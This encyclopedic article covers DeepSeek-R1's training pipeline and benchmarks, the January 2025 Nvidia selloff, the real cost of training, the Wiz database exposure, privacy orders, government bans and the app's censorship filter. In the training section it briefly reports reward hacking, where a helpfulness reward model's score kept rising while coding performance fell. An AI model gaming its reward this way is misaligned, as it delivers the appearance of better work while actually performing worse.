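# DeepSeek-R1: the open reasoning model of January 2025, the market shock and the security backlash

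## How R1 was trained and what DeepSeek released

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out long intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In this work it can try an approach, check it and start again. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware could download and run the model. Within a week, DeepSeek's chat app led the US App Store and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost a record amount of market value. Governments then restricted the app, testers criticised the model's safety, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying.

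DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek was trying to match o1, the first reasoning model, which ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had introduced in September 2024. o1 did far better than earlier models on mathematics and programming, but OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid the raw chain of thought from users. Other laboratories knew that such a model was possible but had to work out for themselves how to build one.

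### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released eight models. R1 was the finished product, and R1-Zero was an experimental version that had learned to reason through trial and error alone. The other six, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, were much smaller, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company could build a paid product on R1, retrain it to behave differently or use its answers to train a competing model without asking or paying DeepSeek.

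DeepSeek published code for running the models but withheld the training code and data, so outsiders could use and alter R1 but not rebuild it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's chains of thought, describes R1-Zero's training material as "reasoning data from unknown sources". DeepSeek later added some details about its data in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

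### The base model

R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek finished in December 2024. A base model has been trained only to predict how a text continues, not yet to answer questions. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from Chinese and English web pages and e-books.

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because most of the network consists of separate blocks called experts. In each layer that contains experts, every token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. This design lets the model store a great deal while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model.

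The quality of this starting model affected how well the reasoning training worked. DeepSeek first tried the training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on its main mathematics test, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Larger models did improve.

### R1-Zero: trial and error without examples

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights until it produces answers similar to a set of examples, many of them written by people. DeepSeek's researchers argued that human examples could limit a reasoning model, because people who write out a solution often omit the checking and reflection. For R1-Zero they skipped this step and went straight to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries answers and training shifts it towards the ones that earn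 a reward.

This training method only works if the answers can be judged. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems in its reasoning data. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers. The prompt set the format, with the reasoning first and the final answer after it. Fixed rules determined the reward. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for keeping to the format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

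A common alternative is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek avoided one here because a model under long training tends to find answers that score well without being better, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more computing power. Reward hacking did occur when DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness in other work on R1, where the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

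To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question and gives it a score called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is the reward for an answer and *std* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is no training signal, so the model learns only from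 questions it gets right some of the time.

GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed periodically. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs another large network to predict the eventual reward from a half-written answer, which is hard when the model may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

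DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The model solved 15.6% of the problems on a single attempt at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. The 77.9% figure comes from DeepSeek's later revision of its paper, and the January preprint gave 71.0%. The headline scores for the finished R1 are the same in both versions.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer. Epoch AI estimates that they averaged around 4,000 tokens over the whole run and about 8,000 by the end. DeepSeek found that words suggesting second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked only after step 8,000. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which the model apparently discovered that it could go back over its own work. This became the best-known claim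 about R1-Zero.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its chains of thought mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, and it often failed to follow instructions about answer format. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

R1's training began with a few thousand worked examples, which DeepSeek called cold-start data. The team took R1-Zero's correct and legible solutions and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 (the ordinary chat model built on V3-Base) rewrite them in a conversational style. DeepSeek says it did this mainly because users like that style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to use no pronoun, whereas R1 more often writes "I". The company warned that this might lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. That is a reason to be cautious about reading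 R1's chain of thought as a spontaneous inner voice.

DeepSeek then ran a round of RL like R1-Zero's, adding a reward for staying in one language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores.

The third stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek had the newly trained model answer a large set of reasoning questions several times each and kept only the correct, readable answers, which gave about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base and trained it on the whole set, so R1 learned much of its reasoning by imitating the earlier model's answers.

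A final round of RL mixed reasoning questions with general requests. Since no rule can score an essay, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for a few hundred steps, to limit reward hacking. DeepSeek says all the training on top of V3-Base, including R1-Zero, cost US$294,000 in chip time.

The scores at each stage show the effect of the extra work. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, AlpacaEval 2.0 compares its answers to general requests with those of another model, and GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions.

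| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After cold-start examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After first RL round | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after final RL) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold-start examples made the model better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss, though R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. The pipeline improved R1's behavior, but most of R1's ability in contest-level mathematics was already present in R1-Zero.

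### R1 against o1

In January 2025, R1 and o1 were close in performance. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 to o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond to o1's 75.7%. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, R1 had a rating of 2029 to o1's 2061. The widest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%.

DeepSeek itself ran the tests on R1 but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on 6, though two of those are the same Codeforces results expressed as a rating and as a percentile. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish results that favor their own models.

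Test questions in the training data may also have distorted R1's scores. V3-Base's training data runs to July 2024, some months after the AIME 2024 contest. DeepSeek filtered out passages that matched test questions word for word but conceded that paraphrases could have remained. The 2025 contest is a cleaner test because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, which suggests that R1's ability was real and that o1 kept a small lead.

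R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It sometimes reasoned at length about trivial questions, and worked examples in the prompt made its answers worse.

### The distilled models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned four models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family on the same 800,000 examples, without using RL.

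To test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a small model to reason as well as imitating R1 could, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps using R1-Zero's method. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. Training on R1's outputs also took far less computing power.

Even the smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics contest, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large model without this kind of reasoning. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Epoch AI notes that if limited fine-tuning on reasoning text can produce a competent reasoner, OpenAI had an obvious motive for hiding o1's chain of thought.

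### Did reinforcement learning create the reasoning?

Research in the following months suggested that much of the skill behind R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% was already in the base model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran V3-Base on 500 competition problems, using R1-Zero's prompt format. With no RL, it already wrote phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". Because R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, this is direct evidence against the popular version of the "aha moment". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did, so the growing count of reflective words is a weak sign of better reasoning.

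Liu and colleagues had a second explanation for the lengthening answers. The form of GRPO they analysed divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, so training favours longer wrong answers. They removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In their test on a small Qwen model, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. Answers still lengthened as rewards rose, so the bias accounts for only part of the growth. It is uncertain how far the bias affected R1-Zero. DeepSeek's published formula for R1 does not divide by length, but its training code is not public, and Liu and colleagues found the division in the code of several public projects whose formulas also omitted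 it.

They also gave a reason to distrust many small-scale copies of the R1-Zero experiment. One Qwen mathematics model averaged 38.2% across five tests when given only the questions, and 0.0% when given the same questions in R1-Zero's prompt format. RL that starts with that format will show a huge gain, but much of it will be the model regaining performance it lost because of the format.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's *k* attempts is correct. With one attempt, the RL-trained models scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30%, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base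 model solved around 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version.

A model given 128 attempts will sometimes guess right, so Yue and colleagues read through the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 5 of 6 problems from the base model and for 4 of 6 from the RL-trained one. The samples are small, but the coding results point the same way, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests in a coding problem. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, by contrast, could bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

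This finding takes little away from R1 for users who ask a question only once. A correct solution that turns up in one attempt out of 128 is of little use to them, especially if they cannot tell which attempt it is. Getting the right answer on the first try is most of what makes a reasoning model useful. The finding also may not carry over to R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues tested models far smaller than V3-Base, and DeepSeek's own results depended strongly on size.

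DeepSeek's position is fairly close to its critics'. It wrote that base models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. To check that RL did not depend on leaked o1-style text, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that predates o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that RL was only reviving reasoning copied from o1. It does not show that RL enabled the model to solve problems the base model could not, because DeepSeek did not compare the two over many attempts at each problem. The safest reading is that V3-Base could already reason, but inconsistently, and that RL made it do so reliably.

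Whether RL can go further may depend on the choice of problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero's method to a range of base models, found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model, because under GRPO a group of 16 wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers the challenge from Yue and colleagues, arguing that RL with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can carry a model beyond its base.

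Since R1, DeepSeek has moved to general models that can also reason, from V3.1 in August 2025 to V4, previewed in April 2026. In September 2026, it began phasing out V4-Pro in favour of the newer V4.1-Flash, which also has open weights under the MIT license (DeepSeek, 2026). Early outside evidence reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) pointed more to good value for money than to a clear lead in ability.

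## The share-price fall of 27 January 2025 and what R1 cost

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, when US stock markets were closed for a public holiday. Later that week Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank to build AI data centers in the United States. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's free chat app climbed the download charts. By Monday 27 January it had passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US App Store, according to AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). DeepSeek limited new registrations that day and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks".

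Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, fell nearly 17% that Monday. It lost $589 billion in market value according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), or $593 billion according to the data firm LSEG. This was the largest one-day loss for any company. The previous record, about $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.1%.

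Other companies that supply data centers fell with Nvidia. By mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom was down more than 19% and Oracle, one of Stargate's main investors, was down about 15% (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Two power companies that had boomed on expected demand from data centers fell further, with Constellation Energy losing 20% and Vistra more than a quarter. Meta, which buys AI chips in bulk and sells none, rose. The pattern suggests that investors were more worried about spending on AI infrastructure than about AI itself, although Microsoft and Alphabet, also big buyers, fell.

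The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the satellite that the Soviet Union put into space in 1957, before the United States had launched one. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive, particularly for its price, and promised that OpenAI would release much better models. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told clients to buy the falling shares. He argued that a competitive chatbot was a much smaller achievement than the infrastructure US companies were building, and that no major US company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek.

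### Why the market moved when it did

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in late December and R1's test scores on 20 January. By 27 January, investors could have been reacting to the cost for a month and to the scores for a week, and DeepSeek announced nothing new about either that day.

One likely explanation is that news reports had confused two DeepSeek models. V3 had a published cost of about $5.6 million, but it was an ordinary chat model. R1 matched o1, but DeepSeek had not yet said what it cost to train. By 27 January, reports were treating V3's cost as R1's. AFP wrote that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million developing its model, and McKenna compared under $6 million with what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1. An o1 rival built for $5.6 million was far more alarming to Nvidia's shareholders than either V3's cost or R1's performance alone.

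The app probably mattered too. Few investors read technical reports, but anyone with a phone could try R1, and the app reached the top of the chart around a weekend, when markets were closed. Investors were also already likely to be thinking about spending, because Stargate had just been announced and Meta and Microsoft were due to report earnings that week. All this is inferred from the timing, since why each investor sold cannot be determined from share prices.

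### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

The case for selling Nvidia was that if a laboratory could train a leading model with a small fraction of the usual computing power, AI companies would need fewer chips and data centers and less electricity. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek really was the "better mousetrap", it "could mean less demand for chips".

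Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. If the cost of an AI answer falls to a tenth, total spending on computing halves if people ask for five times as many answers, but doubles if they ask for twenty times as many. Nadella was betting on something like the second case, which efficiency alone does not guarantee.

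Nvidia argued differently, praising R1 in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware as an example of "test-time scaling", which means improving a model's answers by letting it do more work on each one. That work also needs chips. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering uses far more computing power per question than one that replies at once, so the extra computing needed to run it could cancel out savings in training.

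Nvidia's sales have grown since then, contrary to what the sellers feared. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the fall. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it was $115.8 billion, nearly three times as much and about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-center computing chips to China.

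These figures refute the prediction that cheaper training would soon shrink the market for AI chips. They are weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, which requires that falling costs caused the growth. AI companies were also training larger models, competing with one another and selling products that barely existed in January 2025, so chip sales might have grown just as fast without R1.

Nvidia's share price is a poorer test than its revenue because many other things affect it. The company's value peaked at about $5.88 trillion in 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value* (2026). This was roughly twice its value after the R1 selloff. Its value then fell 46% in seven weeks, to about $3 trillion on 20 November, according to InternetUA's *Акції Nvidia впали на 14%* (2026). An investor who bought at the close on 27 January 2025 and still held the shares on that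 date would have lost most of the gain.

MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a board investigation into his conduct. News of a regulator's inquiry into the company's accounts made it worse. But InternetUA notes that the selling began earlier, with doubts about whether the AI boom could last and growing competition from Google and AMD. On 23 November the shares made the largest one-day gain in value in stock-market history, according to the German article *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026). They were still down 26% for the month on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Investors still worry, as they did in January 2025, that companies might be overspending on AI hardware, but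 cheap training is no longer the main reason.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million and $294,000

DeepSeek calculated both of its cost figures by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a reduced-performance version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips for about two months, or 2.788 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. V3's technical report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

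Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding costs, so Epoch AI recalculated the training cost from the technical details. DeepSeek reported that training on each trillion tokens took its cluster 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore take 2.66 million GPU-hours and cost $5.3 million. Most of the small remainder of the reported cost went on a later stage that trained V3 to handle longer texts.

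Epoch AI also checked whether the chips could have done the work in that time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

To finish this in the reported time, the chips had to run at only about 23% of their theoretical maximum speed. That is low, partly because a model made of many experts spends a lot of time passing data between chips. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated it.

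R1's own cost remained unpublished until September 2025, when the journal Nature published the revised paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to rebuild the sum:

| Training | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,048 chips, about two months | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 chips, 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
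| R1 | 512 chips, 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The last three items add up to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. Many news reports gave $294,000 as the cost of the 80-hour run alone, which cost only $82,000. R1-Zero was the most expensive part, and it belongs in the total because DeepSeek used its solutions to make R1's first training examples.

A more serious mistake is to treat $294,000 as the cost of building R1 from nothing, because that sum paid only for further training of an existing base model, V3. Scientific American said in a subheading that DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000, although the article itself added about $6 million for the base model.

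The $294,000 figure was lower than outsiders had expected. In January Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million for the reasoning training, assuming from DeepSeek's earlier work that each training step used 65,536 answers (64 for each of 1,024 questions). The revised paper gives 512 (16 for each of 32 questions). That is less than a hundredth of the assumed work per step, yet R1-Zero cost a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate, so DeepSeek must have got much less out of each GPU-hour than Epoch AI had supposed. This makes the $294,000 easier to believe, since it covers a seemingly generous amount of chip time for the training the paper describes.

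### What the $5.9 million leaves out

The combined figure of about $5.9 million is a fair estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips and repeat the final training runs, for someone who already knew exactly what to do. To work that out, DeepSeek had to pay researchers and run experiments, some of which failed. Many of the methods behind V3 came from its work on earlier models during 2024.

The R1 paper describes some of the missing work but doesn't give its cost. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and went ahead with the full-sized model because the results were promising. The cost table has no entry for those experiments, the six distilled models or the long reinforcement-learning trial on a Qwen model.

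The figure is also based on renting the chips by the hour, but a company that owns chips pays for them whether or not a training run succeeds. Renting V3's 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million, six times the published total.

DeepSeek's total hardware was probably much larger than that cluster. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and the H100. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. The exact cost is uncertain because SemiAnalysis relied on its own count of the chips, not on accounts published by DeepSeek. Epoch AI's calculation can't be used to check this estimate, because it covered only the chip time of the training runs and left out experiments, staff and overheads.

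The $1.6 billion that critics sometimes presented as the true cost of R1 is as misleading as the $5.6 million. Servers last for years, and DeepSeek used them for many models and for serving its users, and shared them with a hedge fund. No published figure covers the full cost of developing R1, including failed attempts and salaries. It must be well above $5.9 million and well below $1.6 billion.

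### Comparison with American models

Much of the shock came from comparing DeepSeek's final training run with the entire budgets of American companies. McKenna repeated a report that DeepSeek had spent 3% to 5% of what o1 cost, which implies that o1 cost roughly $110 million to $190 million. This compares the reported cost of developing a reasoning model with the cost of chip time for a chat model.

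Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, allows a fairer comparison because Meta also published its GPU-hours. Training took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the faster H100, compared with 2.8 million for V3. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3's. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, and the main reason for the difference is that Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses.

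V3 also did well against models trained with similar amounts of computing, so its design does not explain everything. Epoch AI points out that a smaller Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and scored much lower. Epoch AI credits V3's better results to DeepSeek's technical improvements, some of which dated from its previous model, and possibly to better data.

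Meta was not the most efficient American laboratory, however. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That was several times the cost of V3, but V3 came out months later, when everyone's methods had improved. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading US companies in efficiency. DeepSeek had trained a very good model cheaply, but the evidence does not support the idea that it could match for $6 million what its American rivals had spent hundreds of millions to achieve.

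### R1's price

The gap in customer prices was much wider. At launch DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. An 8,000-token answer, including the chain of thought, cost less than 2 cents from R1 and 48 cents from o1.

Epoch AI doubted that R1 was much cheaper to run, despite its low price. It thought that DeepSeek was selling close to cost while OpenAI was charging a large markup, though it could not rule out that R1 was somewhat more efficient. DeepSeek's pricing of V3 suggests that it was not selling R1 at a heavy loss. V3 costs the same to run per token, and DeepSeek's standard price for its output was $1.10 per million tokens, half of what it charged for R1.

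If Epoch AI was right, the launch prices threatened OpenAI's profit margins more than Nvidia's sales. OpenAI could charge $60 because no one else sold a comparable model. R1 ended that, and its open weights also let other companies compete with DeepSeek on price.

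## Data exposure, government bans, censorship and safety tests

People can use R1 through DeepSeek's app and website or by running a downloaded copy of its weights, and most disputes about its security concern only one of them. The app and website send whatever a user types to DeepSeek's servers, and under its privacy policy the company keeps the data in China. A downloaded copy runs without contacting DeepSeek, so nothing typed into it reaches the company. Microsoft made this distinction in 2025, when it offered R1 on its own cloud service but did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app.

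### The open database

The best-documented leak came from DeepSeek's service, not the model's weights. On 29 January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and the secret keys that programs use to access DeepSeek's systems.

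Wiz's researchers found the database within minutes by searching the publicly accessible parts of DeepSeek's network. It required no password, so an intruder could have taken full control of it and, depending on its settings, might also have copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz says it looked at the database's contents but ran no intrusive commands.

The researchers did not know whom to contact, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* reports that DeepSeek closed the database within 30 minutes and that there is no evidence anyone else found it. But Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told reporters that the database was so easy to find that others probably had, according to The Jerusalem Post.

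### Privacy orders

Privacy regulators also dealt only with DeepSeek's service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. According to its press release *IA*, the Garante asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law.

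The Garante rejected this because people in Italy could still use the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches: DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of data, had no representative in the EU and stored data in China without the safeguards that EU law requires. The order set no end date, though the Garante kept the right to take further decisions after a full investigation.

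DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it admitted that it had not paid enough attention to local law. It suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's recommendation, but existing users could keep using the app. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts there. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The regulator's finding concerned data that DeepSeek had actually passed on, whereas most other governments acted on what might happen to data in China.

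On 27 June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Kamp argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had EU-level protection in China, and had ignored a request in May to fix this or withdraw the app. Apple and Google then had to review the app and decide whether to remove it.

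### Bans on government devices

Other governments acted as employers, telling their own staff not to use DeepSeek. These bans needed no finding that DeepSeek had broken a law.

| Authority | Date | Who it covers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | Navy personnel, at work or privately | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| NASA | 31 January 2025 | Staff, on agency devices and with agency data | Servers outside the United States |
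| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Government bodies | Data leaving Taiwan and information leaks |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | State employees, on state devices | Data harvesting by China |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Unacceptable security risk, including a foreign government's access to data |
| US Commerce Department | By March 2025 | Staff, on government devices | Safety of the department's systems |

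New York and Virginia introduced similar bans in February. That month US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would have banned DeepSeek from government devices at all federal agencies. They cited the security firm Feroot, which had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Feroot did not see any data sent there in its tests.

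The federal government later did much of this without the bill. On 20 October 2026 it published a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order that bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The order dates from 24 July and is based on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. It does apply to contractors, according to Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

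This order goes further than the 2025 bans because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It could therefore apply to an American company's product built on R1's weights, even if the product runs entirely on American servers. But the main reason given for the order does not apply to such a product. In the passages Woollacott quotes, DHS warns about "DeepSeek-hosted instances", which collect personal information and may send sensitive data to China, where the authorities have broad powers to access company systems.

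DHS also fears that the models themselves could contain malware or other weaknesses, which would be a reason to restrict the weights. Woollacott supports this concern by citing critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but these are little evidence of problems in the weights. DHS gave general reasons for its decision, although Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) says that it did not specify the threats. The case against the hosted service is much stronger than the case against the weights.

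The wider ban will also be hard to enforce. Many products could contain R1 because its license is permissive, and an agency may not know what its supplier's software is built on. Udinmwen (2026) notes this difficulty in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* and adds that private and personal use remain legal.

China objected to the early bans as a misuse of national security for political ends. Its foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This statement did not address the concern that Chinese law may entitle the authorities to demand the data. China also responded angrily to the 2026 order, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

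### Censorship in the app and in the weights

In January 2025 many users saw the app start to answer questions on topics such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, then replace the answer with a refusal. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a filter, called the risk control system, that would produce this effect. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, which checks them against 11 standards. The result determines whether the system withdraws the answer.

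Most of the standards cover topics such as violence, fraud and medical advice. One requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and another forbids teaching users to bypass network restrictions. DeepSeek does not specify the local policies, but Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek has not published the filter's keywords either, so its political use is inferred from the standards and from what users saw.

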